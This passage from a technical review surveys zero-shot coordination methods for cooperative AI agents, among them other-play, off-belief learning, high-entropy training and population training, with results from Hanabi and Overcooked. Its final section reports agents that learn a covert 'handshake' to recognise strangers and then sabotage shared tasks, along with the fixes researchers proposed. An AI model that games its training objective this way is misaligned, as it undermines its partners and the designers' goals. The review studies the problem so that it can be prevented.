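Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD and to the version of SAD with the extra prediction task, and again trained twelve agents with each method. Other-play raised the cross-play score in both cases and barely changed the self-play score.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
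| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The prediction task alone did slightly better than other-play alone at closing the gap. The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly after other-play, but cross-play scores fell as the networks grew.

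Some private signals survived other-play. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and other-play used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Relabelling the colours doesn't change this rule, because the rule doesn't mention a particular colour. The rule is still arbitrary, but other-play only removes conventions that choose among symmetric options.

For the trial with 20 board game club members, Hu and colleagues chose their best agent trained with both additions. Each person played one game with this agent and one with the downloaded self-play agent, and the researchers alternated which came first. They told the players nothing about either agent. Two people played each shuffled deck, each with a different agent, to reduce the effect of lucky deals.

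With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 3. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result (p = 0.004). Teams that lost all their lives kept their points instead of dropping to 0 as the usual rules require, so the averages are higher than they would be under those rules.

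This is decent evidence that one agent suited these players better than the other, but weaker evidence for other-play itself, because the winning agent had also learned the prediction task and the two agents came from separate training projects. The players all belonged to one club, knew the game without being experts, and played with each agent once. Even the better agent lost nearly half its games early. Hu and colleagues mention that an earlier program, written by hand to play well with people, averaged around 15 points in a different study.

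### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues ran other-play in all six of their kitchen layouts, shuffling the labels of the ingredients that appear in recipes. The symmetries differ between layouts.

| How the uninformed cook can learn the recipe | Cross-play after plain self-play | Self-play after other-play | Cross-play after other-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner presses a button, small kitchen | −55 | 122 | 4 |
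| Partner presses a button, ring-shaped kitchen | −12 | 121 | −9 |
| Deliveries succeed or fail, small kitchen | −81 | 121 | −3 |
| Deliveries succeed or fail, wide kitchen | −30 | 175 | −11 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, small kitchen | 36 | 149 | 47 |
| Partner puts an ingredient in the pot, wide kitchen | 40 | 162 | 62 |

Cross-play scores improved in every kitchen, but in the first four they rose only to about zero, the score two cooks would get by standing still. The agents did well with their own partners, so they were still using signals that agents they hadn't trained with could not read.

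Some of this may come from how the agents see the kitchen. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, repeated the experiment in the small kitchen where the cooks communicate through the pot, and other-play reached a cross-play score of 116.8 instead of 47. They attribute the improvement to centring each cook's view on the cook, whereas Gessler and colleagues had placed it on a fixed map of the kitchen. With the fixed map, agents developed extra conventions tied to particular places, and relabelling the ingredients did not remove them. Plain self-play reached 104.2 in the new experiments, so the change of view apparently helped more than other-play did.

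### When several policies tie

Treutlein and colleagues found a flaw in the argument that other-play is the best rule for designers to share. The argument assumes that only one policy maximises the objective, or at least that all the policies that do so work together. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. The players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did.

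The levers are interchangeable, so in the first round the players can only guess, and they match half the time. If they match, they share a reference point and can be sure of matching again, either by both repeating the lever they just pulled or by both switching to the other one. If they fail to match, they have to guess again, since the players are interchangeable too and nothing determines which of them should move. Repeating and switching both give an expected total of 0.5, so other-play cannot distinguish between them. Relabelling the levers doesn't help, since "the same lever as last time" means the same thing under every labelling.

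When a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, the pair fails in the second round whenever it succeeded in the first, and its expected total score is −0.5. If half the training runs learn each rule, the average score between separate runs is 0. Treutlein and colleagues trained policies on this game and found both rules in about equal numbers.

The difficulty arises only when there are exactly two levers. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with three. After a match, the players can be sure of matching again only if both repeat their choice, because there are two other levers to switch to. After a mismatch, both can choose the one lever that neither has pulled. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, the expected total over two rounds is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and every other-play run should find the same solution.

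Such ties could also arise in larger games. In Hanabi, SAD with other-play still had a gap of more than 8 points, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties may explain much of it. The rule about the fifth card fits that explanation, since "any colour hint means the fourth card" would survive relabelling just as well. In a kitchen with two candidate ingredients, an onion on the counter could mean "cook this one" or "cook the other one", and both rules survive when the names of the ingredients are shuffled.

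Treutlein and colleagues make the argument precise with the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with its labels shuffled at random, trains a team on it and enters one member. The organiser translates the entries back into a common set of labels and has them play together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning algorithm that scores best when every designer uses it. Other-play alone can fall short, as the example of the two levers shows. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the optimal algorithm is other-play followed by a tie-break, a rule that ranks the tied policies in the same order for every designer, however the labels were shuffled.

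The researchers also built a method for choosing among policies trained with other-play. Each designer trains up to 32 policies. For every policy, a program relabels the records of play, so that the first lever anyone pulls becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on, and the original labels no longer matter. A neural network with random weights then turns each record into a number, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average. Because all the designers used the same random weights, they nearly always kept compatible policies, and cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best.

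This solves the problem as stated but, as Treutlein and colleagues say, defeats its purpose. The designers have to share the random weights, which favour repeating or switching arbitrarily. Designers who can agree on weights could instead agree directly on a convention, such as keeping left. A less arbitrary tie-break might work in this game, such as choosing the simpler rule, which most people would probably say is repeating. A central authority could also issue a tie-break for everyone to use. In neither case would the agents find a common solution independently.

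In another of their games, even a sensible tie-break would choose among the wrong policies. In the first two of three rounds, the players must match on one of two levers, as before. In the third, player 1 alone earns a point for the pair by pulling a third lever. This task is unrelated to matching, but it makes the players distinguishable, so a policy can assign one of them to switch levers after a failed first round while the other repeats. Other-play always learns some such assignment, because it raises the expected total from 1.5 to 2. Treutlein and colleagues think the choice of player is arbitrary and that strangers would do better to guess again. The same issue arises when an owner and an intruder contest a resource, since their roles differ but either could yield.

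Problems like these led Treutlein and colleagues to the restriction described earlier, that designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not the details of its implementation. This restriction allows other-play but rules out the network with shared random weights.

### Learning without a complete list of symmetries

Designers must also specify the symmetries before other-play training begins. In Hanabi they are obvious from the rules, but Gessler and colleagues had to work them out for each layout. It is unclear who would list them for something like city traffic.

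Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, get by with part of the list. They build the symmetries into the network instead of hoping that it learns them from shuffled practice games. A policy is equivariant if relabelling its observations relabels its actions in the same way. "Always pull the 0.9 lever" is equivariant and "always pull lever 4" is not. For a set G of symmetries and a network f with input x, they define a new network

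S(f)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum, over all g in G, of g⁻¹(f(g(x)))

The program shows the network the same situation under each relabelling g in G, uses g⁻¹ to translate each answer back into the original labels, and averages the translated answers. The result is equivariant as long as combining any two relabellings in G gives another one in G. Averaging needs no further training, so a designer can apply it to an agent that has already learned by self-play.

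Averaging cannot by itself produce a good policy. Averaging "always pull lever 4" gives a random choice among the nine levers, which is equivariant but earns only 0.11. In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues trained agents with sets of 5 and 10 of the 120 possible relabellings and then symmetrised them. These agents scored 15.45 and 16.08 in cross-play, hardly different from the 15.32 of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents given the margins of error. The symmetrised teams lost all their lives less often, in 24.3% and 19.7% of games compared with 30.8%. A designer therefore has to know some of the symmetries, but can do about as well with those as with all of them.

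The 2025 work on expected return symmetries by Muglich and colleagues removes this requirement by learning the relabellings. A relabelling only has to turn the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if it changes the rules of the game. Suppose two players score 1 immediately if both press A, or 1 a turn later if both press B. Swapping A and B changes the rules, so it is not an ordinary symmetry. But each choice is worth 1 in total, separate runs may settle on either, and the swap turns one convention into the other. The swap therefore counts as an expected return symmetry, as does every ordinary symmetry.

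To find such relabellings, each designer trains several self-play policies and freezes them. The program swaps two randomly chosen actions, then trains a small network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still score well with both changes applied. The designer keeps the relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for other-play.

In two-player Hanabi, each designer tried 64 relabellings and kept 11. In cross-play, agents trained with plain self-play scored 4.02, those trained with other-play using all 120 colour symmetries scored 8.61, and those trained with other-play using the 11 learned relabellings scored 21.64. These agents used a different base algorithm from SAD, so the 8.61 is not comparable with Hu and colleagues' 15.32. The difference between 8.61 and 21.64 suggests that most of the clashes came from conventions that reordering the colours cannot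 prevent.

The results in OvercookedV2 were much less impressive. In the small kitchen with a button, the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents had become bad at the game. Muglich and colleagues also concede that the method fails with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of levers or observations turns "repeat" into "switch". Treating more options as interchangeable can also prevent agents from using real differences to coordinate. In the example with A and B, two strangers could have agreed on the button that gives its reward sooner, but an agent trained to treat A and B alike can't use that difference.

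### High-entropy training

A much simpler method does better in Hanabi, and it needs no symmetries at all. Many training algorithms add a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. For action probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Programmers usually keep the bonus small, just enough to make an agent try new things. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made it much larger. (A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a cooperative game in which each player sees only part of the situation.)

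The corridor shows why this could work. Let a safe pass earn 1, let the second robot keep left with probability q, and let α be the weight of the entropy bonus. The first robot does best to keep left with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(2q − 1)/α))

If the second robot tilts slightly towards the left, with q = 0.5 + y, then p is about 0.5 + y/(2α). This response is bigger than the original tilt when α is below one half, so the tilt grows into a convention, as it does in ordinary self-play. When α is above one half, the response is smaller, so the tilt dies away and every run ends at the coin toss.

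That doesn't help in the plain corridor, where strangers can do no better than a coin toss. Forkel and colleagues use a game that also has a safe option. Two players each choose A, B or C. They earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if either chooses C. Self-play runs settle on A or on B, and agents from different runs average 0 when paired. Once α passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, all runs give the highest probability to C. After training, the program makes each agent always take its most probable action, so every pair earns 1.

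Forkel and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in every game of this kind. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the symmetries, including ones that nobody has identified. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to noisy training in finite steps, but the authors found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence that the method works in large games is experimental.

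In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues compared a typical bonus of 0.01 with a weight of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Cross-play score, low bonus | Cross-play score, high bonus | Self-play score, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

With a different network, the five-player cross-play score rose to 23.59. Each figure comes from only four or five runs, but the differences are very large, and they come from changing one number in a standard algorithm. A likely reason is that a partner who often acts at random makes private signals unreliable, while the literal content of a hint is true whoever gives it. The runs in each group used the same code and differed only in the seed, so this is an easier test than those discussed later, which use separately written code or human-like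 partners.

The same mechanism explains where high-entropy training does badly. It favours options that score well with a partner who acts partly at random, and the best option for strangers may not be one of them. In a game from Forkel and colleagues, players score 3 for matching on A or on B, 2 for matching on C and nothing for a mismatch. Strangers should choose C and score 2. But with a partner who chooses at random, A and B are worth 1 each and C only 2/3, so agents trained with a high entropy bonus end up choosing between A and B, and average 1.5. The lever game has the same structure, since the 0.9 lever is slightly worse than the others with a random partner. The method should therefore end at 0.11 there, while other-play scores 0.9.

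A second failure appears in a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can send Bob one of two free signals, give up points to show him the animal, or quit for 1 point. Bob can then name the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or quit for 1 point. The free signals have no agreed meaning, so the best plan for strangers is to show the animal. When showing it loses 3 points, high-entropy training finds this plan, which earns 7 overall. When showing it loses 8, the plan would still earn 2, but Alice learns to quit for 1. The large entropy bonus makes Bob sometimes name the wrong animal even after seeing it, so showing it would earn less on average than quitting.

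In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so high that the agents no longer learned to play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen that Benintendi and colleagues tested, the best high-entropy setting scored 125.3 in cross-play, compared with 116.8 for other-play, a difference within the margin of error.

Benintendi and colleagues also built a game in which neither method can help. Two players have to pick the same card out of five, and nothing distinguishes one card from another. With both other-play and high-entropy training, agents from separate runs matched one time in five, which is the chance level, and other-play agents did no better with their own partners. Agents can do better only if they agree on a card during the game. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which parts of the picture its partner's network was attending to,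 combined this with other-play, and trained each agent to attend to the card its partner would attend to next. The two converged on a card over seven steps, and agents from separate runs matched 82% of the time. People do something similar when they follow each other's gaze. Any stranger can see a person's gaze, but independent designers would have to agree to expose their networks' attention in the same form.

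## Off-belief learning: reading actions only for what they show

High-entropy training failed in a guessing game in which Alice could either send Bob a free signal about an animal or pay to show him the animal. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game and a training method that solves it. The agent interprets past actions as if a fixed reference policy, usually one that acts at random, had chosen them. If a partner hints that a card is red, the agent concludes only that the card is red.

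### The Cat and Dog game

In the original version, Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and a wall hides the animal from Bob. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, remove the wall and lose the pair 5 points, or quit, which ends the game with 1 point. Bob then sees the light or, if the wall is gone, the animal. He can name an animal, which gains the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong. He can also quit, which gives the pair 0.5 points.

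If Alice and Bob both take "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, they earn 10 every time. The opposite code works equally well. When they come from separate training runs, their codes match half the time, so they earn 10 or −10 and average 0. If Alice removes the wall instead, she and any Bob who names the animal he sees earn 10 − 5 = 5.

If the codes match with probability m, using the light earns 10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10 on average. This is more than 5 only if m is above 0.75, so Alice needs good reason to think Bob shares her code. Bob needs much less confidence to act on the light, because if he thinks it points to a cat with probability c, naming the cat earns 20c − 10 on average, which beats quitting if c is above 0.525.

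Other-play can also find the wall, provided the designers specify that the two codes are interchangeable. Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries, and it also removes signals that relabelling leaves unchanged, such as the Hanabi rule that any colour hint means "play the fifth card".

### How the training works

The designer first fixes a reference policy, π₀. Suppose that under π₀ Alice picks each of her four actions with probability 1/4, whatever she sees.

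The agent then forms a belief about the hidden facts as if π₀ had made every past move. When Bob sees the light on, Bayes' rule gives

P(cat | on) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½

He learns nothing from the light. If the wall is gone, he sees which animal is there, no matter who removed the wall or why. Hu and colleagues call this kind of information grounded. In general, player i's belief is B(τ | τᵢ) = P(τ | τᵢ, π₀), where τᵢ is everything player i has observed and done, and τ is a full history including the hidden facts.

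Next, the agent works out what each action is worth under that belief, assuming that everyone will use the new policy, π₁, from then on:

Q(a | τᵢ) = the average, over histories τ drawn from B, of (reward for a now + expected later reward if all play π₁)

After seeing only the light, Bob expects 0 from naming an animal and 0.5 from quitting, so he quits. If he sees the animal, he names it and earns 10. Alice can work this out in advance. Using the light is worth 0.5, quitting is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5, so she removes the wall.

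The new policy turns these values into probabilities:

π₁(a | τᵢ) = exp(Q(a | τᵢ)/T) / the sum of exp(Q(b | τᵢ)/T) over all actions b

The temperature T sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. Alice removes the wall about 97% of the time at T = 1, and this rises towards 100% as T approaches zero.

This produces the level-1 policy. For level 2, the designer repeats the procedure with the level-1 policy as the reference, and so on for higher levels. A level-2 agent can learn from its partner's choices because it now assumes a sensible partner instead of a random one. For instance, if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

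### Why separate runs reach the same policy

In ordinary self-play, what Bob can infer from the light depends on Alice's policy, and Alice's best policy depends on how Bob reads the light. The code they settle on therefore depends on chance. In off-belief learning, the reference policy alone determines Bob's belief, so Alice's new policy cannot change how he reads the light.

Hu and colleagues use this to prove that π₀ and T determine π₁. At the last decision in a game, the belief and the rewards give each action a definite value, and the formula turns those values into one set of probabilities. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the game. The proof requires a game of limited length in which players take turns, and a temperature above zero. At zero, π₁ could choose either of two equally good actions, but above zero the formula splits the probability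 between them.

For level 1, designers do not have to agree on π₀. Any reference policy that does not depend on private information gives the same belief, because the probabilities of its actions cancel in Bayes' rule, as the quarters did above.

The proof fails when agents move simultaneously. The corridor has no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is just self-play there and may settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in an order and hiding the first from the second player, who then assumes it was random. The order can affect the result, so designers would have to agree on it.

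A unique policy can also score poorly. In the lever game, a second player who assumes the first chose at random slightly prefers the nine ordinary levers to the one that pays 0.9. At a low temperature, both players therefore choose at random among the nine and score about 0.11, far below other-play's score.

In the game Cat and Dog, Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents with each method. When agents from different self-play pairs played together, they scored 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes matched. Level-1 off-belief agents removed the wall and scored 5 in every pairing.

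Hu and colleagues also tried cognitive hierarchies, an older idea from the study of human players. Each level learns the best response to partners from lower levels, starting from a random one. Level 1 does badly because it assumes that its partner's future moves are random as well as its past ones. A random Bob names the right animal, names the wrong one or quits with equal probability, so removing the wall is worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, and Alice quits instead. In the experiment, higher levels immediately adopted incompatible light codes. This result may depend on how they trained the levels, since an Alice who responded perfectly to level-1 Bobs alone would remove the wall.

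Off-belief learning also had trouble at higher levels, where separate runs began to diverge because small errors in rare situations grow from one level to the next. Suppose imperfect training leaves a level-1 Alice turning the light on 1.1% of the time when she sees a cat and 0.9% when she sees a dog. A level-2 Bob who sees the light on then believes in a cat with probability 0.011/0.020 = 0.55. That is above 0.525, so he says "cat", and a level-2 Alice can earn 10 by using the light as a code that began as an accidental difference of 0.2 percentage points. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature as one remedy.

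### Hanabi without conventions, and with a few

Hanabi is too large to compute exact beliefs, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a player's hidden hand as if the reference policy had made all past moves. At each step of a practice game, the program samples a possible hand from this network and places it in a simulated copy of the game. It plays the agent's action there, uses the current policy to choose the partner's reply, and takes the simulated rewards as the learning target. The real game continues separately and provides the next situation. Giving the literal odds to ordinary self-play agents would not be enough, because they could still develop conventions on top of them.

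The table gives their two-player results, along with those of other-play on the same network and of k-level reasoning. K-level reasoning is a form of cognitive hierarchy in which each level responds only to the level just below it.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
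| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| K-level, all levels together, plus a best response | 23.40 | 23.29 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 of the 25 points using only literal information. These agents know both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. They play others knowing only the rank, usually when any colour would fit, and sometimes risk playing an unknown card late in the game if they have lives to spare.

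Later measurements support the description of level 1 as almost free of conventions. Fukushima and colleagues found that level-1 plays failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than the literal odds predict, compared with 21.7 points at level 5. The average literal risk of the cards played rose from 7.8% at level 1 to 24.1% at level 5, yet fewer plays failed at level 5. Fukushima and Puphal report a gap of 1.2 points when the level-1 agents came from different runs, so the small gap does not depend on a private code.

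Even a random hint in Hanabi reveals a little about the rest of the hand. A hint must match at least one card, so a partner who chooses hints at random is more likely to name red if the hand contains few other colours and ranks. In simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, random legal hints produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

The conventions at higher levels come from the game. A level-1 agent hints colour first in some situations and rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a card that is safe to play. A level-2 agent can infer something from that order, and later levels build on it. Because each run starts from nearly the same level-1 policy, the runs develop similar conventions. The level-4 agents also worked better with a network trained to imitate people than other-play agents did.

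### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning at first seems unlikely to work in Hanabi, as in Cat and Dog. A level-1 agent expects its partner to ignore hints and averages fewer than 4 points. Hu and colleagues had already tried the approach in their work on other-play but did not reach high cross-play scores.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, traced much of the trouble to training one level at a time. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. Its partner never changed during training, so it had learned habits specific to that partner. Pairs that had trained together lost all their lives in 0.4% of games, compared with 19.8% for pairs that had not.

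Training all the levels at the same time raised the cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14. Each agent now practises with a partner that starts out nearly random and keeps changing, so the partner's actions carry less private information. Cui and colleagues checked this by training a network to guess hidden cards from a level-1 agent's games. The network guessed less accurately from games played at ten stages of the agent's training than from games played by the finished agent. Adding one more agent, trained to play well with every level, raised the score to 23.29, slightly below the score for off-belief learning but with a simpler method.

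### Unfamiliar situations and off-team learning

The network that predicts hidden hands is trained on games played by the reference policy but has to work in games played by the new policy. This matters most at level 1, where the reference policy plays at random, scores close to zero and seldom reaches the positions that a 20-point team reaches. Cui, Hu and colleagues developed two fixes in *Off-Team Learning* (2022).

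The first repair lets the new policy play the real game. At each step, the network generates a hand, the reference policy makes a move from that hypothetical position, and the network trains on the result. It thus learns what the reference policy's moves would reveal in positions that policy rarely reaches by itself. In a harder test, teams had only two lives and the program did not reject impossible hands. There, the repair raised the share of generated hands that were possible from about 83% to over 99.5%, and the level-1 cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15.

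In the second repair, each agent also practises with partners from neighbouring levels. It still interprets their past moves as if the reference policy had made them, so it meets new situations without learning its partners' codes. In standard Hanabi, plain off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 in cross-play at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With both repairs, it reached 24.30. Cui and colleagues call their procedures rough approximations, and the gain in the standard game is small.

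### What the method costs

Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can start from any imagined situation, whereas K-level reasoning needs only ordinary practice games. Starting this way is easy in a card game, since the program only has to swap one hand for another. A driving simulator would have to restart traffic with different hidden facts, such as where another car is heading, and continue realistically from there.

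The training is also slow. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor for a single two-player run up to level 6, compared with more than 40 for a run of high-entropy training. High-entropy training scored 24.45 in cross-play, and off-belief learning scored 24.30. The Hanabi results therefore no longer give much reason to prefer off-belief learning, but the Cat and Dog results do. When the penalty for removing the wall is 8, Alice quits after high-entropy training. After off-belief learning, Bob reliably names what he sees, so Alice removes the wall and earns 2.

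A more basic limitation is that the agents ignore conventions formed during play. In the game with three levers and two rounds, strangers who build on what happened in the first round average 4/3. An off-belief agent treats its partner's first pull as random, so it doesn't use that pull to predict the second. With the moves put in order, as Hu and colleagues suggest, both players guess again and average 2/3. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other within a game and that agents would need new methods to do the same.

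### Coordinating too little and too much

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) names two opposite mistakes. Agents under-coordinate when they keep to a safe option although they could have established a convention. They over-coordinate when they rely on an arbitrary convention that the partner may not share, as language models often did in Cat and Dog. Off-belief learning is prone to under-coordination, and self-play to over-coordination.

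Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination the lesser fault because over-coordination can fail catastrophically. In Cat and Dog, each fault loses 5 points on average compared with the better choice. Alice under-coordinates if she removes the wall for a Bob who shares her code, and she over-coordinates if she uses the light with a Bob from another run. But half of the over-coordinated games end at −10, which is 15 points worse than removing the wall. The case for caution is that these failures are severe and that strangers seldom share a code.

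The longer two partners play, the more points they lose by being cautious. Over 100 rounds with three levers, players who keep guessing would average about 33 points, while players who use the first round to agree would average more than 99. Hayler and colleagues consider it an open problem how to achieve such gains without bringing back the brittle conventions of self-play.

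## Training with a population of different partners

Off-belief agents do not adapt to a partner's convention during play. Population-based training tries to produce an agent that does. The designer first builds a varied collection of partners, P, and then trains one agent to do well with all of them. This agent is a best response to the collection, meaning that its policy π maximises

the average, over all partners π′ in P, of J(π, π′)

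If half the robots in a collection keep left in the corridor and half keep right, an agent that must pick a side without seeing its partner can average only 5 points. If it can watch its partner approach, it can match the side the partner leans towards and earn close to 10. The method therefore needs a game that gives the agent time to observe its partner, and a collection that includes robots similar to the partner it will meet.

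### Fictitious Co-Play

The standard method is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train 32 agents by self-play, varying only the random seed, and keep three versions of each: the untrained network, a partly trained version that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent. A new agent then trains with all 96, which no longer learn. Varying the seed is meant to produce partners with different conventions, and including the earlier versions is meant to add less skilled partners.

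Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked. The table gives the average number of soups a pair delivered per game across five kitchens.

| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Same method, finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Both agents trained with partners from 32 separate runs, so they probably met similar conventions. Leaving out the early versions still cut the score with the imitation network by more than half, so much of the benefit must come from practice with clumsy partners, who stand in the way and leave things in odd places. This fits with what Gessler and colleagues found, that separately trained agents fail in Overcooked largely because they meet unfamiliar positions. Adding more runs helped less. The score with the imitation network rose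 from 8.4 for a population of 4 to 10.6 for 32, and only to 10.8 for 128.

For the trial with people, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants online. Each played 20 one-minute games in the five kitchens, with agents from different training methods in random order, and earned ten cents per soup. After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred. Besides their own agents, the researchers tested agents trained through self-play, agents from a group of 32 that trained with one another, and agents trained with a network that imitates people.

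People delivered the most soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and preferred it to each of the others, though only narrowly to the agent trained with models that imitate people (p = 0.047). It also shared the kitchen more like a person would. In kitchens with two pots, it used the pot it used more 55.5% of the time, while the other agents mostly used one pot.

The win over human data is less impressive because the imitation network was trained on so little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and set half of the data aside for testing. Both cooks in Overcooked can see everything, so the trial could not test whether the agent understands a stranger's signals.

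### Making the partners differ on purpose

Separate training runs may find one convention many times and never find another. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. Later methods therefore reward the partners for differing from each other.

One of these is TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, whose objective appears in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026). It trains n partners π₁, …, πₙ and their common best response, BR, at the same time, and maximises

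J(BR, BR) + α × JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + the sum, over all i, of [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)]

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and α sets its weight. The divergence is the entropy of the partners' average behaviour minus the average of their separate entropies. If one robot always keeps left and another always keeps right, their average behaviour is left or right with equal probability, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each robot's own behaviour has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both always keep left, the divergence is 0.

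The method in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards the entropy of the population's average behaviour, without subtracting anything for each agent's own randomness. Two robots that each pick a side by coin toss therefore count as being as varied as a pair in which one keeps left and the other keeps right. As in Fictitious Co-Play, a final agent then trains with the finished population.

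Teams can behave differently and still share a convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A cook from one team could join the other without trouble, yet the teams score as entirely different on a statistical measure. The choice of measure may not matter much. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022), replacing a measure based on single actions with TrajeDi's hardly changed the scores.

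Sarkar and colleagues instead look for conventions that fail with one another. Their method, CoMeDi, trains one policy at a time and rewards each new policy π for

J(π, π) − the highest J(π, π*) among the policies π* already found

If the collection holds only run A from the invented table in the first section, run C is worth 4, because it scores 21 with itself and an average of 17 with A. Run B is worth 14, because it scores 19 with itself and an average of 5 with A. B is the better addition because an agent that can play with A can already play with C.

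If each future partner plays with whichever member of the collection suits it best, adding π provably raises the expected score by at least the difference above multiplied by the probability that a future partner plays π. Nobody knows that probability, so CoMeDi leaves it out of the reward, and a policy that no real partner would play can therefore receive a high reward.

LIPO, an earlier method, uses a similar reward but trains all the policies at once, which can make training unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025).

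### Sabotage and its repairs

When agents are trained to score badly with strangers, the easiest way to do it is to recognise the strangers and then sabotage the game. Sarkar and colleagues call the recognition step a handshake. In their example, a cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up. If the plate is still there a moment later, the cook treats the partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. Two teams could cook in the same way after the handshake and still count as incompatible. An agent that trained with them would learn to pick up plates even though this doesn't help with the cooking.

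CoMeDi discourages sabotage with a method called mixed-play. Some training games open with a random mixture of moves from games between team-mates and games between strangers. At a random moment, the game switches without notice to ordinary play between team-mates, with the usual reward for soup. An untouched plate no longer means that the cook will be rewarded for failing, so sabotage starts to lose points. In a trial where people played Overcooked with AI agents, an agent trained on the resulting conventions did better than a self-play agent and one trained on a statistically varied population.

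In Hanabi, a method called ADVERSITY prevents sabotage in a way that resembles off-belief learning. It reinterprets a game with a stranger by inventing hidden cards that would make the same moves plausible between team-mates. This can't work in a kitchen game where both cooks see everything, because it depends on hidden information.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, report that sabotage persisted in both kinds of method. They propose a general rule that every policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner, even if it does badly with others. In their small example, action E loses the pair a point whatever the other player does. An adversary rewarded for its partner's failures always picks E, and the partner learns nothing because no reply helps. The rule excludes E, so if the partner plays A, the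 adversary picks D, which would be the right move with a partner who plays B. The partner can learn from this and ends up mixing A and B equally, which earns at least 0.5 on average with any rational player.

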